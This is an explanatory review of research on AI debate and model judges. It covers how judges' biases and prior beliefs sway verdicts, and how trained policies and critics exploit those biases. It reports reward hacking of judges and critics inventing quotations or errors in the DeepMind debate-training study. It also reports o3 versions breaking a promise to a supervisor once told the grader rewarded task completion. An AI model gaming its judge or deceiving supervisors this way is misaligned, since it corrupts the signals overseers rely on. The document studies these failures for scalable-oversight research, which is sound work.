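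This finding concerns credibility because a judge that doesn't check has to decide whom to believe. Suppose the critic says that a program crashes when its input is an empty list. Tracing the program with that input will show the judge whether this is true, however confident the critic sounds. But if the judge only notes that the proposer and the critic disagree, it can fall back on tone, length, order or its own opinion, all of which can mislead it. Elasky and colleagues did not test which of these cues their judges used.

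In the pairings that improved, debate lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its rate of rejecting right ones about the same, so the judge's sensitivity rose. Consultancy mostly changed the judges' threshold, making them more willing to agree with the proposer whether or not the solution was right.

The evidence for the role of checking is weaker than the table may suggest. The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the experiment cannot show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking mattered more. The judges that improved also ended up within three points of the critic's own score, as they would have if they had adopted the critic's verdict. The main evidence that they did more is their written reasoning, which does not always show what decided a verdict. The gain also depends on the prompt.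 With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

The judges did just as well when they saw only the critic's opening statement and no rebuttals, so the improvement came from one independent opinion they could check, not from cross-examination of the liar. Rebuttals may still be useful when developers train models with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that such training makes models less likely to win reward by exploiting the judge.

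A judge can verify a claim and still defer to a named source. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judge models that could inspect a computer system to see whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false warning attributed to an expert, and it failed the agent with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99. This is a single example, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

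### People who already hold a view

Judges usually have prior beliefs about the topic of a debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people through an online platform, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones.

 

The judges rated 121 factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after a debate or a consultancy session with GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

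In consultancy, people readily believed a lone adviser. When the consultant argued against a judge's wrong answer, the judge switched to the right one 75% of the time. When it argued against a right answer, the judge gave that answer up 51% of the time. Those rates correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.65, so the judges could only weakly tell good advice from bad. When the consultant argued against their right answers, people with mainstream views gave up 60% of them, compared with 39% for sceptics. Mainstream judges therefore benefited more from a second model that could object. Their final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy, while the difference for sceptics was 5 points and not significant.

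Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, though not by much in absolute terms. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the average after consultancy.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific statement. The study collected 507 human judgments under five conditions. Its main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when one person judged one debate. In the consultancy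 condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. Judging from the percentages, 92 people judged alone after a debate, and this group happened to start well below 50%. Their accuracy would have moved back towards 50% if they had only guessed again, and 57.6% is not significantly better than guessing in a group that small. But in two other conditions, people also judged a debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This combined gain of around 10 points is a better estimate than 16 and stronger evidence that debate helped.

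Carro and colleagues found that people gained almost nothing from discussing the debate afterwards. Combining their separate answers worked better. With each person's vote weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

### Models that already hold a view

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. The table shows the judges' accuracy when the researchers gave them no belief to adopt.

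| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, but not significantly. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from above chance to slightly below it. The title contrasts how much people and models improved, not their final accuracy. All five larger models were more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so they had less room to improve and more correct answers that the debate could change.

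To create judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed models to adopt a true or false view of the general topic. When the assigned view was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures may partly measure obedience, because the researchers told each model to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned view could have been following the first instruction.

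When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Discussion reduced the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. The judges seem to have been influenced more by the majority's view than by which answer was correct, much as the phrase "it is widely acknowledged" raised belief in claims elsewhere. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but those judges also had different personas, so the variety of models may not be the reason.

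### When agreement passes for a good argument

A judge can use what it already knows without being biased. If it is 90% sure of an answer, it should need strong evidence to abandon it. Suppose an opponent makes an argument that is three times as likely to be available if the answer is wrong as if it is right. The judge's confidence should then fall from 90% to 75% (from odds of 9:1 to 3:1). A second independent argument of the same strength should lower it to 50%, and a third to 25%. Arguments can therefore correct a mistaken judge, provided it weighs each one on its merits.

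A judge goes wrong when it rates an argument by whether it agrees with the conclusion. A judge that starts out 90% confident in an answer stays at 90% if it dismisses the opposing argument as worthless. If it also treats a bare assertion of its answer as three-to-one evidence in favour, its confidence rises to 96%. This counts its prior belief twice, so a debate can leave it more confident in a wrong answer.

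There is good evidence that language models' prior beliefs bias how they rate arguments. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were from 1 to 7. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" received a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" received a 6. Neither sentence contains an argument, and human raters gave both a 1. The models often wrote that a statement lacked evidence but still gave it a high score. Telling them to judge only the rhetoric did not remove the bias when claims were false or harmful.

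When models judged debates between two debaters whose speeches had identical structures, they also gave higher scores to the debater on the true side, by 0.36 points for OLMo-3-7B and 2.22 for Gemma-2-9b. Asking for explicit reasoning made OLMo's gap about eight times as large.

This habit leads to the right verdict when the judge knows the fact being debated, but it doesn't help with questions the judge can't answer, which are the ones scalable oversight is for. To show that the habit doesn't depend on truth, Zahraei and colleagues trained a model on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik. The model's ratings shifted by a little over one point on average. In extreme cases, its rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect.

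A judge's prior beliefs also complicate an experiment that seems to support the original hope for debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions before a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge. All four won more often when they defended the answer they had consistently given before the debates than when they argued against it. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard.

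But the judge may have already shared the debaters' views, since language models learn from similar text and often favour the same answers. The judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating, and the paper suggests that the judge's own beliefs played a large part. A different judge, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without seeing the debates and rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The debaters therefore won more often with the arguments that GPT-5 considered worse. Comparing questions on which the judge and debater disagree would help to separate the two explanations.

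### Adding style to one side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation can win a debate. They had models argue over whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: putting certain information first to anchor the judge's view, using logical fallacies, adding jargon or making the arguments longer. They left the other side's arguments unchanged. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

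People chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker's arguments were altered, and 50% of the time when the second speaker's arguments were altered. The study's main result is half of that difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for each alteration separately were similar, but none was statistically significant.

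| Alteration | Shift towards the altered side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The researchers gave the longer side an extra supporting reason, so the longer arguments differed in more than style. A judge may have been right to give that reason some weight. Jargon added no evidence, so it is a better test of style.

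Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of alterations that had seemed to work on the models, not the average effect of adding jargon or length. If people and models respond to the same wording, this selection makes the estimate too high for ordinary debates.

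It is hard to say by how much, because the screen was easy to pass. If each model randomly changed its verdict 5% of the time in each direction, an alteration with no effect would still pass about 20% of the time. A failed version could also be replaced until one passed, so the screen may have removed few weak alterations. The screen doesn't invalidate the finding that people's verdicts shifted, because those verdicts played no part in the selection. But the debates can't be used to compare people with the six models, whose responses determined which debates remained. The estimate from the selected alterations may be more relevant to a debater trained to win, because training also keeps whatever wording sways the judge.

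The shift does not necessarily lower average accuracy. Liu and colleagues altered the culprit's accuser and the innocent suspect's accuser equally often, so the alterations favored the right verdict about as often as the wrong one. Accuracy falls when the debater with the weaker case relies on such alterations more than the opponent does.

People were also more accurate when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when that debater spoke second (41%). This suggests a considerable advantage for the first speaker, but each story used only one speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so part of the gap could arise because the two stories where the accuser spoke first were easier. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from differences in difficulty.

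Only 30% of participants who saw an altered debate could say which side was altered. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) studied how style affects models acting as judges. It used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and varied the length of answers from 30 to 300 words. Even the smaller models could argue for false claims well enough that judges confidently gave the wrong verdict. The experiment tested persuasion more than it tested debate's ability to resist it, because each side spoke only once and could not expose the other's errors.

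### People and models compared

Whether people or models judge debates better depends largely on what they know beforehand. When the evidence was in a story that neither could read, people were more accurate than models, but debate raised both groups' accuracy by 28 points over answering without help. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, people and ordinary model judges were almost equally accurate, at 70.1% and 69.8%. Models told to adopt the background and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5%. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues on scientific statements, the larger models were much more accurate than people before the debates, but people improved more.

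These patterns fit Carro and colleagues' suggestion that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when it has to overturn a belief. They don't show that people are less biased. People in the COVID-19 study abandoned half their right answers after hearing from a lone consultant, and those in the detective study moved towards whichever side had been altered.

Speaking order may affect people and models in opposite ways. When debaters spoke in turn in the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues, the model judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. People in the detective study favoured the first speaker. The second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument and has the last word, so some of that advantage may come from better arguments. The two studies used different kinds of questions, and neither compared people and models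 on the same debates.

No published debate study appears to have varied the debaters' dialect or fluency. The debaters are nearly always language models writing polished standard English, so the two sides sound alike. Dialect and fluency would matter more if a debater quoted a witness who spoke African American English, or if a person with limited English argued against a model. Debate could increase a judge's dialect bias because it compares two sides directly, and side-by-side comparison increased most dialect gaps in Kondapally and colleagues' trait ratings. It could also reduce the bias, because an opponent who exposes a real error gives the judge better evidence than dialect. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by rewriting one side's speeches in another dialect while keeping the evidence the same, then repeating the test with the other side.

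## Training against a biased judge

When a judge model's verdicts serve as training rewards, its biases can change the model it is judging. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces many answers, software scores each one, and the developer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the score comes from a judge model. Developers don't need a judge when software can check the answer, but many goals are harder to check. Google DeepMind's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the example of a coding agent, whose code should be maintainable as well as pass tests.

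A policy can raise its score by giving better answers or by exploiting the judge's errors (judge hacking). A credibility bias is one such error. If the judge rates confident answers as more credible, training can make the policy sound more confident whether or not it is right.

### How selection enlarges a small bias

The simplest way to train against a judge is to generate several answers, keep the one the judge scores highest, and train the policy to write more like it. Suppose the judge's score is

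*S* = *Q* + *bT*,

where *Q* is the answer's quality, *T* is a feature of its style that has nothing to do with quality, and *b* is the size of the bias. Let *Q* and *T* be independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let *b* be 0.5. This is a moderate bias. Given two random answers, the judge would still choose the better one about 85% of the time.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages *m* = 1.77. An unbiased judge would therefore select answers with an average quality of 1.77 and an average style of 0. The biased judge's scores have a variance of 1 + *b*², and its selections average

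quality = *m* / √(1 + *b*²) ≈ 1.58  and  style = *bm* / √(1 + *b*²) ≈ 0.79.

Quality falls by only 0.19, but the average selected answer now has more of the favoured style than 79% of unselected ones. If the policy learns to write like the selected answers and the process repeats, its answers keep gaining more of that style.

The bias does more damage once quality stops varying. A policy that already answers as well as it can produces 16 answers that differ mainly in style. Selection then raises style by 1.77 each round for any *b* above zero. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has a similar effect. It compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question and divides the differences by their standard deviation. If eight answers are equally good, this makes a tiny bonus for style count as much as a large difference in quality normally would.

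Style and quality may also be correlated. The table shows the average quality and style of the selected answers for three correlations, again with *b* = 0.5 for the biased judge.

| Correlation | Unbiased judge: quality, style | Biased judge: quality, style |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.77, −0.88 | 1.53, 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.77, 0.00 | 1.58, 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.77, 0.88 | 1.67, 1.33 |

The bias does less harm when answers in the style the judge favors also tend to be good. It does more harm when style and quality are negatively correlated, as might happen if the most careful answers were also the most hedged.

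These figures assume that the judge perceives quality perfectly and gives style the same weight at every level. A judge that perceives quality poorly could benefit from giving some weight to a style that correlates with quality. But the correlation comes from answers written before training. Once the policy learns to sound confident on every question, confidence no longer distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

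### Random and systematic errors

If the judge had no bias but made random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the answer it rated highest out of 16 would again have an average quality of 1.58, so in a single round the two faults lower quality equally. Averaging eight verdicts on each answer would raise that figure to 1.74 for the judge with random errors but leave it at 1.58 for the biased judge. A policy also can't learn to exploit random errors, because no feature of the text predicts them.

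Judge models make many systematic errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reviews studies in which judges' verdicts depended on the order of the answers, the wording of the prompt and the model's confidence. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers, the kind of error a policy can exploit. People make systematic errors too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and moral blind spots among the human flaws that can enter a training signal.

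In a debate, a bias may cancel out because both sides can use it. Let *e* be the strength of a side's evidence as the judge perceives it, and *s* its use of a favoured style. The truthful side wins if

(*e*<sub>true</sub> − *e*<sub>false</sub>) + *b*(*s*<sub>true</sub> − *s*<sub>false</sub>) > 0.

If both sides use the style equally, the second term is zero and the outcome depends on the evidence. The bias favours falsehood only if the false side gains more from the style. A confident style could easily have this effect, since an honest debater who is unsure has to hedge and judges often penalise hedging. Jargon could too, if it made flaws harder to find, because the false side has more flaws to hide.

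Debaters can also choose what to argue about. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a person who answers at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, when nobody knows which ones. Suppose that fraction is 1% and a dishonest debater can rest its case on any of 100 smaller questions. If the errors are scattered at random, the person has a 63% chance of getting at least one of those questions wrong. A trained debater may learn to find such a question. A low error rate on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on the questions that come up in debates.

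Irving proposes letting the opposing debater overrule the human answers to a fraction ε of questions. The debater defending a claim could then win only with an argument that still holds if that fraction of the answers is wrong. Readers objected that ε is hard to measure on questions without known answers, and that the opponent might be able to overrule every human answer relevant to a particular claim. One suggested way to measure ε is to have teams of experts spend longer on a sample of questions.

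In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) also argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors' errors are fairly independent but can make shared errors worse. If nine jurors are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 73% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each juror's accuracy to 40% on some type of question, the majority is right 27% of the time. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in the human supervision that training depends on.

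Juries of language models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority verdict of nine models was right 72% of the time. The paper estimates that independent errors would have given about 94%. The simple formula used for the jurors above gives 87%, based on the individual accuracy of 68% that the paper mentions. The shortfall is large by either estimate. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that combining different families of models did not make their errors independent.

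### Debate as a training method

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, tested whether an opponent protects a judge during training. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

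In the RLAIF baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge assessed it eight times. The reward was the share of verdicts that accepted the final answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the policy acted as a critic and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. If the solver's reward was *r*, the critic's was 1 − *r*. The researchers trained the same model in both roles. For comparison, they also trained a policy with rewards from software that checked its answers against an answer key. In the other versions, they used the key only to measure results.

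Their measure of judge hacking was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A falling MCC means the judge is getting worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

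In the baseline, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With debate, the MCC remained stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

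To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only half of each batch of training examples taught the policy to write solutions. Slower training could delay judge hacking as well as learning, so some of the stability may not be due to the critic. This is probably not the whole explanation, since neither player improved consistently later in the run and accuracy still held up.

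### Weaker judges and exploitative critics

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then hacked the judge faster. Debate helped, and adding a round in which the solver answered the critic helped more. With this rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge without a rebuttal. The rebuttal did not help with the standard judge. In the untrained debates by Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, removing rebuttals made no difference even to weak judges.

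The critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players.

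Telling the critic to be honest did not solve the problem. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Later it rarely did, because conceding lowered its reward. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or errors. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also describes a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The paper therefore recommends checking, before using debate to produce rewards, that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

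Hacking was also faster when the judge compared two solutions and the policy was rewarded for the preferred one than in the baseline, where the judge assessed one solution at a time. The judge based its preferences partly on things other than correctness. This result fits the earlier evidence that pairwise judging magnifies biases, and it matters because developers often collect preferences in pairs.

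Hacking also developed faster when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They infer that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge makes similar errors on every question while each question needs different mathematical skills. A credibility bias would be especially easy to exploit, since a model can add a confident tone to any answer.

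### What sets the pace of judge hacking

The rate of hacking might depend on how good the judge is, or on how its ability compares with the policy's. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. There were 42 training runs across 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges saw each solution but no reference answer.

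Wang measured how much of the judge's original resistance to wrong answers disappeared:

*h* = (*FPR* − *FPR*₀) / (1 − *FPR*₀),

where *FPR* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *FPR*₀ is that share before training. If a judge first accepts 20% of wrong answers and later accepts 60%, *h* is 0.5. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters. The second column gives the average number of training steps before *h* reached 0.3, and the third gives its average over steps 101 to 150. The last two columns compare the start of training with step 150.

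| Judge | Steps to *h* = 0.3 | Later *h* | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 13 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

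Within a family of models, the larger judge lost less of its resistance. But the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed widely, so size alone was not enough to protect a judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training generally held up better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* likewise found that stronger judges were less biased, though they still had some bias. One measure of their preference for padded answers fell from 0.55 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to about 0.13 in models from the developer MiniMax.

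Two planned comparisons in Wang's study count against the idea that the gap in ability determines how quickly judges reach *h* = 0.5. In one, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy got there after about 26 steps, while the other judge, which was better at recognising right answers, took about 90. However, Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the effects of judge quality and the ability gap statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the study provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger model. The DeepMind result for the weakened judge fits either explanation, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap.

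To check whether the judges caused the poor learning, Wang also trained both policies with an answer key. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), whereas no judge produced an average gain above 4 points. The smaller policy did not improve significantly even with the key, so the judges alone don't explain its failure to improve. However, its accuracy held steady with the key and fell to 2% under the weakest judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar problem when a model trains on its own judgments without a reference answer.

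### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can drift towards a judge's preferences through trial and error, without representing the judge. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader, the automated process that scores it, is likely to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

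They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred one Python style, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. The choices included single or double quotation marks, which make no difference to whether a program is correct. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at which the two copies use the style that the grader prefers in the first set, the gap between them is

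Δ = log[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − log[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)].

A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the average Δ grew as o3's training progressed. It changed little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or another authority rather than against the grader. Training had therefore made the model more responsive specifically to the grader's supposed preferences.

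The researchers saw the same trend when they tested honesty. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

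The researchers planted these beliefs in versions of o3 that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model reasons this way about a judge. But they do suggest that a model could adopt a style because it expects the grader to like it. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues in which models that learned invented facts about reward models' preferences then acted on those preferences. A capable model that learned from published research that judges favour confident answers might start giving more confident answers, though nobody appears to have tested this.

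### Whether training has taught models to sound credible

The critic in the DeepMind experiment is the clearest example of a policy learning a style that its judge favours. Its critiques grew longer when there was no word limit. Length can make an argument look thorough, but it also gives a critic more room for real or invented objections.

The evidence that confident language sways judges is weaker. Late in training, solvers in the RLAIF baseline used authoritative language, and critics with the highest word limit used bold text and emphatic wording. Judges often gave high rewards to wrong answers with these features. But the researchers found these patterns by reading transcripts, partly with automated help, and did not test whether tone caused the judge's approval. Authoritative wording may have contributed little, because the baseline policies also learned other ways to mislead the judge,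 one of which appeared in about 90% of answers less than a third of the way through training.

Other studies leave the question open. Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use jargon and other rhetorical devices, and did not study whether training would produce them. In one of Wang's pairings, the wrong answers that the judge accepted averaged 186 tokens (pieces of words) and the other answers averaged 183, so length does not explain why the judge accepted the wrong ones. Wang did not measure how confident the answers sounded.

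No published training run appears to show a policy adopting a prestige dialect because its judge prefers it. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested preferred answers in standard English to versions that software had translated into African American English, which could push a policy toward standard English. But if all the answers a policy samples are already in standard English, a penalty for African American English changes nothing. The penalty would matter more for a policy that sometimes replies in African American English to users who write in it, because training could eliminate those replies.

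Researchers could test for all three effects by training two copies of a policy against the same judge. For one copy, software would rewrite every answer in a uniform tone, length and dialect before the judge scored it. If only the other copy became more confident, became wordier or used standard English more consistently, the judge's response to style would be the likely cause. Measuring confidence separately for right and wrong answers would show whether the policy had learned to sound sure only when it was right.

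## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

Rewriting every answer in one tone could reduce the bias as well as test for it. Researchers have tried this on judge models, along with better prompts, extra training, juries and human review. In most of these trials, the judge chose the better of two chatbot answers, and in few did it judge whether something was true. A remedy can also make a judge agree with people more often without making it less biased.

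### Better prompts and reversed orders

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the widest comparison, compared a plain prompt with eight other strategies on five judges, in runs from April to June 2025. Soumik measured the biases using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the version with a given feature minus the share against it, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the version with that feature.

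Formatting had the largest effect. When two answers had the same content but one used headings and lists and the other used plain prose, the scores in favour of the formatted version were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias, measured with two identical answers, was at most 0.04. On 30 of the formatting pairs, the judges other than GPT-4o chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators.

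Soumik gives full results for four strategies. With a rubric, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, the judge must analyse the answers before choosing. In a position swap, the judge compares the answers twice, with their order reversed the second time, and the software records a tie if the verdicts disagree. The combined strategy puts the rubric and the step-by-step reasoning into one prompt and runs it in both orders. The table shows how often each judge matched human preferences on 400 pairs of chatbot answers.

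| Judge | Plain prompt | Position swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Three gains remained statistically significant after correction for the 20 comparisons: 11.5 points for Claude with the combined strategy, 7.5 for Flash with the same strategy, and 7.3 for Claude with reasoning. The last is the least certain, because it remained significant in Soumik's regression but not in a simpler paired test. The rubric alone made no significant difference for any judge.

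The combined strategy produced the largest gain in agreement with people, although Claude's formatting bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. Reasoning reduced the formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Pro agreed with people no more often than before.

Part of Flash's gain may have come from choosing "tie" more often. It called 4% of the pairs ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined one, while people had called 24% ties. Claude's gain can't have come from this, since its ties fell from 24% to 12%. On a second benchmark, where one answer is clearly better and a tie is always wrong, the position swap lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on that benchmark from 74% to 87%.

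The rubric and the reasoning each need one call to the model, and the other two strategies need two. The combined strategy cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison with Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told every judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, then ran the CALM bias tests. For each cue, they counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. Reversing the order changed at most 6% of verdicts in five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

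GPT-4o's figure of 21 is compatible with its tiny position bias in Soumik's test, because that test used identical answers and let the judge declare a tie. Order has more chance to affect the verdict when the two answers differ but are similar in quality.

The instruction did not eliminate other biases. All five 2026 judges still marked down a good answer when it contained padding, and they reacted to emotional tone and invented citations as strongly as the 2024 judges did. Every judge received the instruction, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

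Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text and cost far less than ordinary judges. The order of the answers affected all eight models' answers despite the instruction. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities always removes this bias, because each answer appears once in each position. This doubles the cost, and it changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

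### Hiding the author

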